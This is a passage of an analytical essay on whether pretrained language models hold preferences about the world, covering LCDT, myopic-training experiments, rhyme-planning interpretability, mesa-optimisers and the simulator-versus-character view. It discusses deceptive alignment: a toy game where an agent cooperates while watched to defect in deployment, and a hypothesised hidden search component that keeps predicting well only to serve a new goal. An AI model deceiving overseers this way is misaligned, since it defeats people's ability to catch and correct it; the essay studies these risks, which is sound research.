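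In the bank case, depositors make decisions, so an LCDT forecaster would drop the causal arrow from its forecast to the run. If it held fixed a guess that it would publish 0.3, it would expect a run rate of 0.34 and publish 0.34. One round of retraining produces the same forecast, and the forecaster has no incentive to steer the run.

The post tests LCDT on a game about deception. At a training stage, an overseer is watching, and defecting earns 1 point and ends the game, while cooperating lets the agent move on. At a deployment stage, nobody is watching, and defecting earns 4 points. Cooperating at the last stage earns nothing. The agent can't tell which stage it is in. With one stage of each kind, an agent that defects with probability d earns d + 4d(1 − d) points on average. This peaks at about 1.56 when d is 5/8, compared with 1 for always defecting. The best policy therefore involves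 sometimes cooperating to get past the overseer.

An LCDT agent assumes that the overseer won't react to it, so it expects no benefit from either cooperating or defecting in training. It always defects because it expects to benefit from defecting in deployment, so its developers catch it in training, as LCDT's designers intend.

The rule prevents some useful behavior. An LCDT agent would have no reason to ask a person to open a door, because it assumes the request will have no effect. The post therefore suggests using LCDT for systems that imitate or simulate others. The rule also works only if the agent's model of the world correctly identifies which parts are agents. If it represents a person as a collection of non-agent mechanisms, it can again manipulate that person. An LCDT agent can still make long-term plans that don't depend on anyone else's decisions, such as starting a paperclip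 factory that its later self may continue.

A commenter on the post points out that, in terms of causal influence diagrams, cutting these arrows removes an instrumental control incentive on other agents' decisions. The counterfactual oracle, by contrast, breaks a causal chain at its first link. The commenter doubts that LCDT removes every incentive to deceive, and gives the example of a robot footballer that is better at kicking to the left. If the robot's fixed guess is that it usually kicks left, it expects the goalkeeper to go left, so it kicks right. Another commenter replies that this hides nothing about what the robot wants. The first commenter later accepts that the example works only if the goalkeeper learns over repeated games.

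It is unclear what any of this implies for a language model, since pretraining doesn't select a decision rule for situations where outputs have effects. If a model sacrificed accuracy on fixed text to coordinate with copies of itself, its loss would rise and training would correct it. But training would not correct a model that did this only when it could tell it was generating text. Some users of base models report that larger ones start to write as though they recognise that they are generating text, because that text drifts away from anything in the corpus. Others doubt these reports and have asked for reproducible examples.

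Asking a model about its preferences doesn't settle the question either. In a 2022 study, some language models gave answers that expressed willingness to sacrifice short-term gain for long-term gain. Most of the agent-like tendencies in that study increased with model size and the amount of reinforcement learning. But a predictor can give such answers because the character it is writing would give them.

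### Whether the network prepares for later words

A computation, unlike a decision rule, can be tested for myopia by retraining the network. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) consider two explanations for why researchers can partly predict later tokens from a transformer's internal activations at an earlier position. Under the *pre-caching* hypothesis, the network computes things that don't help with the current token, because they will help with later ones. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, it computes only what helps with the current token, which happens to help with later ones too.

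To separate the two, we can write ℓ_j for the loss at position j and θ_i for the weights used at position i. (A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but treating them as separate shows where each adjustment comes from.) Training changes the weights according to how each ℓ_j varies with each θ_i, for i ≤ j. The terms with i = j improve the current prediction. The terms with i < j adjust earlier computation to help later predictions, which can teach the network to pre-cache. *Myopic training* removes the terms with i < j. The resulting network can still read from earlier positions, but it has not been trained to compute anything there for the benefit of later predictions.

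Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparation helps. At each step, the network sees a random number and a signal. Usually it only has to repeat the number, but with probability p it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating each sine when its number arrives and adding them up when needed is easier than calculating all ten at once. The table shows the loss for two-layer transformers, divided by p. Always answering zero would give 1.26.

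| Chance that the sum is needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training | Myopic loss as a multiple of ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | about 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | about 60 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | about 340 |
| 1 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | about 170 |

The ordinary network learned to store the sines even when p was 0.01 and each sine had about a 90 per cent chance of never being used (0.99^10 is 0.904). Networks can therefore learn to pre-cache.

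Myopic training raised the loss only slightly on ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 nats per token with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the ordinary model gave the actual next token about 13 per cent more probability on average. A network that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network still got most of the benefit of context from breadcrumbs, the features that earlier positions compute for their own predictions.

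They also trained another network to measure how much accuracy the ordinary model gave up to prepare for later tokens. This network read the ordinary model's stored results and only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02.

Wu and colleagues tested Pythia, an open family of models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The performance gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. These models began from ordinary pretrained weights, so the comparison is less clean than the one for GPT-2. An earlier informal experiment, published without figures, found a similar trend from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Arithmetic also depends heavily on preparation. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary network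 was right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the myopic one.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third source of apparent foresight, which they call *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at position nine will often also appear at position five, even if it is useless there. In a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, both circuit sharing and pre-caching helped it represent squares that did not affect the next move, though it represented them less well than squares that did.

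They also trained networks on simple children's stories, where the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. That gap is more than six times as large as GPT-2's. These were tiny networks trained on different text, so the gap evidently depends on more than size. The myopic networks represented parts of speech about as well as the ordinary ones, so basic grammar did not seem to need pre-caching.

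Rofin and colleagues then removed individual features from the activations of the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They counted a feature as more pre-cached if removing it mostly changed later predictions rather than the next one. The most and least pre-cached features were often related to code or other formal text. The pre-cached features contributed less than others to predicting later tokens from current activations. This supports breadcrumbs as the explanation for why those activations predict later tokens, even though pre-caching also improves the model's predictions.

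Being able to read a future token from a network's activations is weak evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher could read many future numbers from its activations, but the model doesn't need to plan to produce them. The paper requires causal evidence that a model works backwards from a goal to the words that lead up to it. Similarly, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires a representation of the future token to influence the words before it. It contrasts this with improvisation, in which the model chooses the token only when it reaches that position.

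Rhyming couplets are a common test case for planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses two standards. The weaker one requires that the coming rhyme can be read from the activations at one position much better than at others. The stricter one also involves replacing those activations with ones from a run aimed at a different rhyme, which must largely redirect the model to that rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) also tests whether the activations help cause the rhyme, and whether the words before the rhyme make it more likely. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

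The foresight also tends to be short. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), when models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, their computation before the first new word carried information mainly about the next few words. It carried more about distant tokens when the task was to find a path between two fixed points. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that when models generated random samples, their activations predicted distant samples much less well than near ones. The predictions improved as the models' own samples accumulated in the text, which may mean that a model follows the pattern in what it has already written more than a plan it made at the start.

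### Trying to detect the trade from behaviour

In 2022, two researchers tried to test OpenAI's InstructGPT models for non-myopia without looking inside them. They defined a language model as non-myopic if it can accept a higher loss on the next token in exchange for a lower loss over several tokens. Each prompt asked the model to choose with equal probability between two statements labelled A and B. One statement might be an obscene rant and the other an offer of help. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two labels. The labels are harmless in themselves, so a model that avoided the rant's label seemed to be anticipating the words that would follow it.

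The experiment used more than 1,000 prompts, made by combining about 32 pairs of statements with about 25 templates. Three of the four InstructGPT models leaned noticeably away from the offensive option. The GPT-3 base models did not, and the InstructGPT models showed no such lean when the two options were equally offensive or equally harmless.

The researchers then realised that a myopic model could do the same if it had learned to give a low probability to any token closely associated with offensive text, including the letter A beside a rant. They also planned to compare prompts that lead the model to repeat the whole statement with prompts for which the label alone is enough. If the model avoided the rant more strongly when it would have to write it out, that would be better evidence of a trade-off.

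OpenAI's training method also complicates the result. The researchers chose these models as examples of reinforcement learning on whole answers, but OpenAI later explained that it had trained most models of this kind by supervised learning, on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given top marks. Those models learned to imitate well-rated answers and were not rewarded for their own.

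A critic questioned whether any experiment like this could work. In the critic's example, a plain predictor reads a prompt stating that an AI never says anything offensive. It avoids the label that leads to the rant because avoiding it is the likely continuation. A second model is trained to imitate the first without the prompt, and a third is trained by reinforcement learning to avoid offensive conversations. All three behave alike, so the critic thought that either all or none should count as myopic. The researchers replied that the prompt explains the first model's choice, while a trade-off across tokens is the likelier explanation for the third's. This seems right about how the models came to behave as they do, but it implies that behaviour alone can't show the difference.

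Another commenter objected to the definition itself. A model that minimises a proper loss on fixed text gives the same probabilities whether it takes into account the next token alone or the next twenty, as in the "Dear" and "Once" example. The definition can therefore distinguish myopic from non-myopic models when they have limited capacity, like Oesterheld's toy model, or were trained on some other score, but not when they are ideal predictors. The commenter thought a trade-off across separate conversations would be a clearer warning sign.

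Others pointed out that a model has to anticipate later words to predict the next one. To choose between "a" and "an" before the name of an animal, it has to guess which animal is coming. The researchers regarded this as consistent with myopia because the guess about the animal helps predict "a" or "an".

They also suggested a more direct test for a base model. Suppose that in training the word "this" was followed by ordinary English 9,999 times and once by a strange symbol and then a long string of the letter "a". The correct probability for the symbol is 0.01 per cent. A model that steered towards predictable text would choose it far more often, since the letters after it are very easy to predict. Such cases are hard to find in a huge training corpus, but the test is a good one because it looks for the pull towards predictability that separates the steering forecaster from the honest ones.

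### Which kinds a base model has

| Property | Base model | Bearing on world-directed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: early work rewarded for later tokens | yes, so not myopic | little |
| Objective: outputs rewarded for their consequences | no, so myopic | direct |
| Decision rule | unknown | limits how far ahead preferences reach |
| Computation | prepares for later tokens, to a degree that varies with size and task | little |

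The lookahead that Wu and colleagues measured doesn't give a base model preferences about the world outside its text. A meteorologist may think about next week's weather to predict tomorrow's without wanting rain. Preparing for a later word changes how well the network predicts that word, but in pretraining it can't change the word itself. Lookahead may still matter for safety, because a system with a goal in the world would need it to pursue that goal over many steps.

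The evidence bearing on porby's claim comes from the objective, since pretraining on fixed text does not reward a model for the effects of its outputs. Applying the control-incentive test and LawZero's requirement led to the same conclusion, which no longer holds when developers reward a model for whole answers it wrote. But the lack of reward for effects is a property of the training signal, and the trained network need not share it. A network with its own goal that predicted the corpus equally well would have the same loss, and none of the comparisons on fixed text would reveal the goal.

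## Looking inside the network for search towards an objective

The computation inside a network might reveal whether the network has a goal of its own, which the loss on fixed text can't. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through a set of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents.

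TreeQN, a game-playing network designed to search a tree of predicted future states, is an optimiser by this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the search for a good shape. Training is an optimiser too, since it searches possible weights for those with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training could produce a network that is also an optimiser, with an objective nobody specified. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, and stress that the word refers to an algorithm the network runs, not to a separate agent inside it.

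In one of their examples, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training happen to be red. An agent that plans routes to doors and an agent that plans routes to red things earn the same reward, so the wrong objective could go unnoticed. The two agents behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

The definition deliberately ignores behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a network uses from its *behavioural objective*, the one an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of what it does. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective. Looking inside the network is a way around that problem.

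### Three checks

To apply the definition to a claim about world-directed preferences, a researcher would need to make three checks:

- *Search*: what options does the network compare, if any?
- *Objective*: where does it represent the standard by which it compares them?
- *World*: does that standard score an option by what it would bring about, or only by how well it predicts something already settled?

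A network that passes the search and objective checks is an optimiser, but it counts against porby's claim only if it also passes the world check.

Suppose three networks forecast runs at the bank, where a published forecast q produces a run rate of 0.1 + 0.8q. The *memoriser* always outputs 0 because training fixed that answer in its weights. The *steering searcher* tries every forecast from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and works out how depositors would react to each. It computes an expected penalty of 0.1 for a forecast of 0, 0.154 for 0.1 and 0.25 for 0.5. Forecasts of 0 and 1 tie for the lowest penalty, and it publishes the lower number, 0. The *honest searcher* tries the same eleven forecasts but scores all of them against the run rate that yesterday's forecast produced. If yesterday's forecast was 0.3, that rate is 0.34, so it publishes 0.3, the closest option.

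The memoriser and the steering searcher publish the same forecast, but the steering searcher passes all three checks and the memoriser passes none. The honest searcher passes the search and objective checks but fails the world check, because it treats the run rate as given. To tell the two searchers apart from the inside, a researcher would look for the network's estimate of the run rate and see whether it changes between candidate forecasts.

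Nobody has found a neatly laid-out search towards an objective inside a large network. Researchers mostly use two tools to look for one. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. In *activation patching*, researchers copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output changes accordingly, the network can use the information at that place.

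### Gradient descent within a prompt

A transformer can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues claimed in 2023 that transformers do this by running gradient descent on the examples, which would mean that their weights contain a small training procedure.

Arithmetic shows why this is possible. Suppose the prompt gives two pairs, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for y when x = 3. A learner assumes that y = wx, starts with w = 0 and takes one gradient step of size η on half the summed squared error. Its new w is η Σ xᵢyᵢ, so its prediction for a new x is

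η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

In its simplest linear form, attention multiplies the current input by each earlier input and adds up the earlier answers, weighted by these products. Multiplied by the step size η, this sum equals the prediction of the model y = wx after one step of gradient descent on half the summed squared error, starting from w = 0. Suppose the earlier inputs are 1 and 2, their answers are 2 and 4, and the current input is 3. If η is 0.2, w becomes 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and the prediction is 6. If η is 0.1, the first step gives w = 1, the second gives 1.5, and every further step halves the remaining distance to 2. A network could in principle perform one step in each layer.

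Researchers dispute whether pretrained language models do this. The equation holds for linear attention and a prompt laid out as pairs of numbers, but language models use nonlinear attention and learn from ordinary prose. Matching answers wouldn't settle the question either, because a network that had simply learned to recognize doubling would also answer 6.

Even a network that did run gradient descent would be a borderline case for the search check. The options would be successive values of w, but a single step can equally be described as adding up stored answers weighted by similarity, which involves no search. The squared error need not appear as a number, because the network uses only its slope. The world check is easier to apply, and the network fails it, because the examples are already in the prompt and fitting them changes nothing outside the prompt. So it matters little for porby's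 claim who is right about pretrained models.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence that a language model works towards a target comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million *features*, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, and traced which features led to which outputs. They then tested the results by changing activations in the original model.

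Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of steering had no effect at any other token.

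This is good evidence of a target that shapes what comes before it. The two candidate words active together are options, and the features for the rhyming sound are something like a standard. But the experiments don't show the model comparing the lines each word would lead to. The sound features activate words that fit them, which may be closer to recall than to search. The target is also a property of the text, so the model fails the world check. Since Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished commercial product, the result isn't direct evidence about base models.

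Later studies of open models differ on how common this is. *Where's the Plan?* used patching on Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama model families. The researchers ran a model on a line ending in, say, "fright", and replaced its activations at one token with those from a line ending in "fear". The table shows how often the model then completed the couplet to rhyme with the substituted line.

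| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma behaves like Claude 3.5 Haiku. From about layer 30 of its 62 layers, patching stops working at the rhyme word and starts working at the line break. Five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, account for most of the transfer. Patching only the route through those five heads redirected the rhyme 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. The other models seem to retrieve the rhyme from the rhyme word when it is needed, even though a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model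 of every family.

*What's the plan?*, by contrast, calls implicit planning universal. The study calculated the average difference between a model's activations on lines with two different rhymes, then added 1.5 times this difference at a single token, either the line break or the last word. This shifted the rhyme in both base and post-trained models. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a plan. Both studies find that changing the last word's activations changes the rhyme, but *Where's the Plan?* treats this as the model using its context and counts only an effect at the line break as planning.

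Findings also conflict on whether the rest of the line leads up to the rhyme. *What's the plan?* took the second line of each couplet on its own, removed its last word and had the model supply a new one. Every model returned to the intended rhyme more often than chance. Topic could explain part of this, since a couplet about nightfall drifts towards "light" even without planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found little such preparation in couplets by Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Steering the features for rhyming sounds moved the larger models to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, against a normal success rate of about 60 per cent. But the lines written under steering made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original lines did.

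The same models did plan one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always chose "a". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the models had got wrong.

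*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests a reason why longer plans are rare. In pretraining, the model always continues from the true text, so even if it fails to prepare for a later word, the text it is given already contains the right preparation. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output, so it may be under more pressure to plan. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis, but the hypothesis fits the distinction between pretraining and post-training in the causal diagrams.

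### Look-ahead in games

In a game, a network looks ahead to a state of the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. The full program explicitly searches through future positions, but its network alone can suggest a move from a single pass over the current position.

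The researchers chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They made a corrupted version of each, copied activations from the corrupted puzzle into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the odds of the correct move fell. The odds fell unusually far when they patched the square where the player's second move would land (the third move of the sequence, after the opponent's reply). The square of the current move and the square that differed between the two puzzles also mattered, while the others mattered much less. Particular attention heads carry information from the third move's square back to the first's. The squares of the opponent's reply were not as important, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found with probes that the network does encode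 the opponent's moves, even where patching was inconclusive.

The result goes against the common assumption that chess networks like this one are purely reactive, like AlphaGo's policy network. But the experiments show the network following only one line of play. They don't show it comparing several or identify a standard by which it ranks outcomes, so the objective check remains open. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and concludes that the look-ahead still operates but learned priors override it. If so, the network can work out the winning line and still choose a more conventional move, which means it isn't simply choosing the option that scores highest.

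Leela's network learned partly as a predictor. Its training data are games the program plays against itself, and it is trained to predict the moves that the explicit search favoured. The aim of winning therefore belongs primarily to the search that produced the data. The network may look ahead because this is the best way to predict a player who does. A base model that had read enough chess games could learn to look ahead for the same reason. Its look-ahead would be about chess pieces, even though its training rewarded only prediction.

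Researchers have also reported learned look-ahead in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Unlike a predictor, a network rewarded for solving these puzzles earns its reward through the effects of its own moves, so look-ahead would be better evidence that it has a preference about the boxes.

GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that navigated grids, comes closest to passing the objective check. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that probes could recover the goal's location and several upcoming moves from the model's activations. Longer plans were easier to recover before the model wrote out its reasoning, while afterwards the activations held more information about the next step. But the prompt named the goal, and finding the goal's location in the activations is different from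 finding that the model compares routes to it.

### Where the checks become unreliable

The search check relies on a clear line between searching and reacting, but enough stored rules of thumb can produce the same moves as a search. The difference may matter less than the definition implies. A small network that learned to head for the nearest key in a game without comparing options can cause the same trouble as one that plans a route to it. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives they ultimately worry about.

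People are also a hard case for this definition. The 2019 paper uses them as its main illustration, since evolution selected for reproduction and produced brains that pursue other things. But presumably no part of the brain stores a single objective and scores plans against it. The definition is too strict if that disqualifies humans, but if a looser kind of representation is enough, it is hard to say which networks lack one.

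There is no agreed test for whether an objective is "explicitly represented". A probe can detect the coming rhyme in Llama-3.1-70B at the line break, but patching indicates that the model makes almost no use of it there. Patching can also mislead, because an activation that redirects the output when a researcher inserts it may have little effect when the model runs normally, as *Where's the Plan?* notes. A model that represents a target word, such as "rabbit", does not necessarily represent an objective, which would also have to rank "habit" against "rabbit" and both against a line that doesn't rhyme.

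These problems weaken positive findings, and negative findings are weaker still because the tools miss so much. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and found features for planned words in only about half the poems. In the other poems, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead or the method had missed the plan. porby's claim is negative, so finding no objective in a base model's activations would support it only modestly.

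### Flint's definition from the outside

In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define" and mentioned Alex Flint's work as an alternative. Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimising system* without reference to its internal structure, as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

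Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, starting from a guess of 1. If someone overwrites the current guess while it runs, the program corrects itself and reaches the same answer. With his code, though, a starting guess of −1 leads to the negative root and a guess of 100 makes the estimates diverge, so his claim that any starting number works is too strong. A ball in a valley is an optimising system, and so is a tree, which regrows after somebody cuts it. Billiard balls aren't, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap again fails to qualify, this time because water that escapes has no tendency to return, so the target set is no smaller than the set of starting points.

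By this definition, the retrained forecaster, its developers' retraining and the depositors together form an optimising system. If somebody changes the forecast to 0.9, the next round of retraining brings it to 0.82, the one after to 0.756, and eventually it returns to 0.5. The system's target includes runs on half of the banks, although no part of it scores anything by what happens to banks. The steering forecaster's training also qualifies, with 0 and 1 as targets. The static forecaster's stored answer doesn't recover if somebody overwrites it, because nobody retrains it.

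Flint's definition can therefore detect a drift that matters to depositors and that Hubinger and colleagues' checks would miss. For the same reason, it is a poor test of preference, since a spreading disease is an optimising system under it. The definition is also hard to apply to a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in one step, because there is no intermediate guess to disturb.

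Flint says that a feed-forward network that recognises faces is not an optimising system, and a base model's single pass from text to probabilities is the same kind of process. The program that samples from the model and feeds the words back is a better candidate. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* comes close to testing it. The researchers steered models towards a different rhyme as the models wrote the second line of a couplet, then removed the last word, switched off the steering and had the models finish the line. The models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 per cent of cases. By Flint's standard, a model completing a couplet is therefore a weak optimising system whose target is a set of texts that rhyme.

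Flint also asks how easily a small change can give a system a new target while leaving it just as robust. He calls this *retargetability*. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because changing a few memory cells can send the vase somewhere else, but a ball in a valley is not. Language models are extremely retargetable. Replacing activations at a single token changed the rhyme in most of Gemma-3-27B's couplets, and a reader can do the same by editing the first line.

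## Deciding whether the network or the character it plays is being judged

If changing one line of a prompt gives a language model a new target, a goal found by a test may come from the prompt. A base model can write text that expresses goals the network lacks, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting anyone dead. Anyone who applies the formal criteria to a language model therefore has to decide whether to judge the network or the character it is playing.

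### One set of weights, many characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, call the base model, together with the program that draws words from it, a *simulator*. The characters that appear when it runs are *simulacra*. They credit this framing to janus, a pseudonymous writer who set it out in 2022. On this account, the network resembles the laws of physics, which govern both players in a chess match and favour neither. One scene can contain two characters who want opposite things, and either can disappear when the story moves on.

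Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part, and illustrate this with a guessing game. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, so it had not chosen one beforehand. In the same way, many characters could have written the text so far, and each new line rules some out.

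Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot can commit to an object by writing it in a hidden note. A goal recorded in a reasoning model's intermediate steps could persist through a long task in the same way.

In the *FAQ*, porby applies the distinction to chess. Someone trains a predictor on a wide range of text, then prompts it with the record of a very strong player. The predictor writes strong moves and beats human opponents. On porby's account, only the simulated player has a preference about the board, because the network can still predict everything else it learned to predict. porby contrasts this with a machine with unlimited computing power that searches for the actions least likely to end in defeat. That machine also wins, but it would have reason to interfere with its opponent or anything else that might make it lose. The simulated player has no such reason, since nothing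 in the records or the prompt implies it. porby adds in a footnote that even the character is probably closer to a device for continuing a chess record at the right level of skill than to someone who values winning above all.

porby then imagines training a second predictor on the first one's chess moves. If its training also covers plenty of other text, chess remains one conditional behaviour among many. If its training covers nothing but chess, little constrains what it does elsewhere, which leaves more room for unconditional preferences, though porby still wouldn't expect a chess maximiser. The argument for separating the network from the character is therefore strongest when the network has many other characters to play.

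### Two scores for the same network

The distinction can be stated as a choice between two probability distributions. Let z be a kind of writer, x a prompt and y the text that follows. The network's probability for y is

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z).

The first factor is the probability of each kind of writer given the prompt, and the second is the distribution over what that writer would write. *R²A* (2026), a paper on steering the personas of language models, similarly splits behaviour into persona "selection" and persona "realization". According to the paper, the split describes behaviour and does not require the network to have a separate part for each factor. A test for preferences can use either the unprompted distribution over all text or the distribution given a particular prompt x.

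Suppose that a corpus contains records of a game in which every turn offers two moves, one of which wins. In 0.1 per cent of the texts, the writer always picks the winning move. In the rest, the writer flips a coin. A perfect predictor with no prompt gives the winning move a probability of

p = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005.

For a choice between two options, the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) towards winning is ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5005 this is about 0.0000005 nats, compared with a maximum of 0.69.

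Suppose the network gets a prompt that is 10,000 times more likely to come from a writer who always wins than from a coin-flipper, such as a heading that names a famous champion. The prompt raises the odds on the winning kind of writer from 1:999 to about 10:1. The chance of the winning move becomes 0.909 + 0.091 × 0.5, or about 0.955, and the MEG is 0.51 nats. The prompt has raised the MEG about a million-fold without changing the weights.

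| How much likelier the prompt is under a writer who always wins | Share of that kind of writer | Chance of the winning move | MEG towards winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.1% | 0.5005 | 0.0000005 |
| 100 times | 9% | 0.545 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 0.750 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 times | 91% | 0.955 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 times | 99% | 0.995 | 0.66 |

The network's own output can make a character more likely, just as the prompt can. Each winning move doubles the odds that the writer always wins rather than choosing moves by coin flip. A coin-flipper makes ten winning moves in a row about once in a thousand tries, so ten in a row raise the odds from about 1 to 1,000 to roughly even. The network then gives the next winning move a probability of about 0.75. After 14 in a row, the evidence is stronger than that from the prompt that raised the odds 10,000-fold. A character with a goal can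 therefore emerge in a long text even if nobody steered the text towards it.

porby's description condition, which rules out unconditional preferences, concerns the first row of the table. The network almost meets it, since its lean towards winning is tiny until something in the text calls for it. But the rarity condition gives a different answer. If the writers who always win were dangerous, a share of one in a thousand would be far too high, because porby wants the chance of such behaviour to be much smaller than that. An average over all text can hide a character that turns up often enough to matter.

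### Whose goal is it?

Shanahan and colleagues hold that only the characters can have goals, and only in the sense that they convincingly act as if they do. The simulator has no beliefs, preferences or agency of its own. The best argument for this view is that the same weights can produce a character's enemy as readily as the character, so attributing either one's goal to the network doesn't explain what the network will do next. The view also gives a sensible account of jailbreaks, the prompts that get chatbots to issue threats or abuse. On this account, chatbots respond this way because the training text contains unpleasant people whom the model can imitate, not because the prompt has brought out a hidden personality.

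Shanahan and colleagues accept that a played goal can do as much damage as a real one. If a chatbot can send emails or move money, they write, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot", and a user who has lost savings to a role-played fraud will not care which it was. Characters' actions are therefore worth monitoring, but the distinction still helps to predict behaviour. A network with a goal of its own would pursue it under every prompt, whereas a character's goal should disappear when the network stops playing that character.

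*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) contrasts two views of the network. The first pictures it as a masked "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the network has its own agency and plays the friendly assistant only as a means to some other end. On the "operating system" view, the network runs the assistant as a simulation engine would and has no ends of its own.

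The strongest argument for a hidden agent is that training for good prediction might favour one. porby sketches the most likely route. Training produces a general-purpose search component that can work towards any target, and the network comes to use it for a large share of its predictions. The component grows capable enough to recognise that it is in training. Its target then changes from predicting text to something else, and it keeps predicting well only because that serves the new target.

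porby doubts that training would converge on such a component, that the change could happen too fast for training to reverse it, and that the component could predict equally well while also doing a harder job. Any stray goal that appeared before the component could hide it would have made predictions worse, and training would have removed it. These are reasonable doubts, but they are estimates of what training tends to do, and porby would like to see people try to produce the failure in small models.

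A model's confessions are poor evidence for a hidden agent. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, the start of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal and let it finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Anthropic's training would have encouraged that goal. More likely, the network produced the kind of secret that an AI in a story would have.

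A third position is that no fact settles whether the goal belongs to the network or the character, beyond which description is more useful. The table is the best evidence for this position, because nothing in the weights marks one row as the network's real score, and people choose which prompts to count. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument that a goal-directedness score depends partly on the observer also applies here.

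But the positions predict different behaviour. Suppose that a network has a slight preference of its own for winning, which makes the coin-flippers choose the winning move 51 per cent of the time. The unprompted chance of a winning move becomes 0.5105 and the MEG about 0.0002 nats, more than 400 times the score that the rare winners produce alone. The score is so much higher because every character shares the network's preference, while the winners appear too rarely to change the average much. About 10,000 unprompted moves would be enough to detect a shift of one percentage point.

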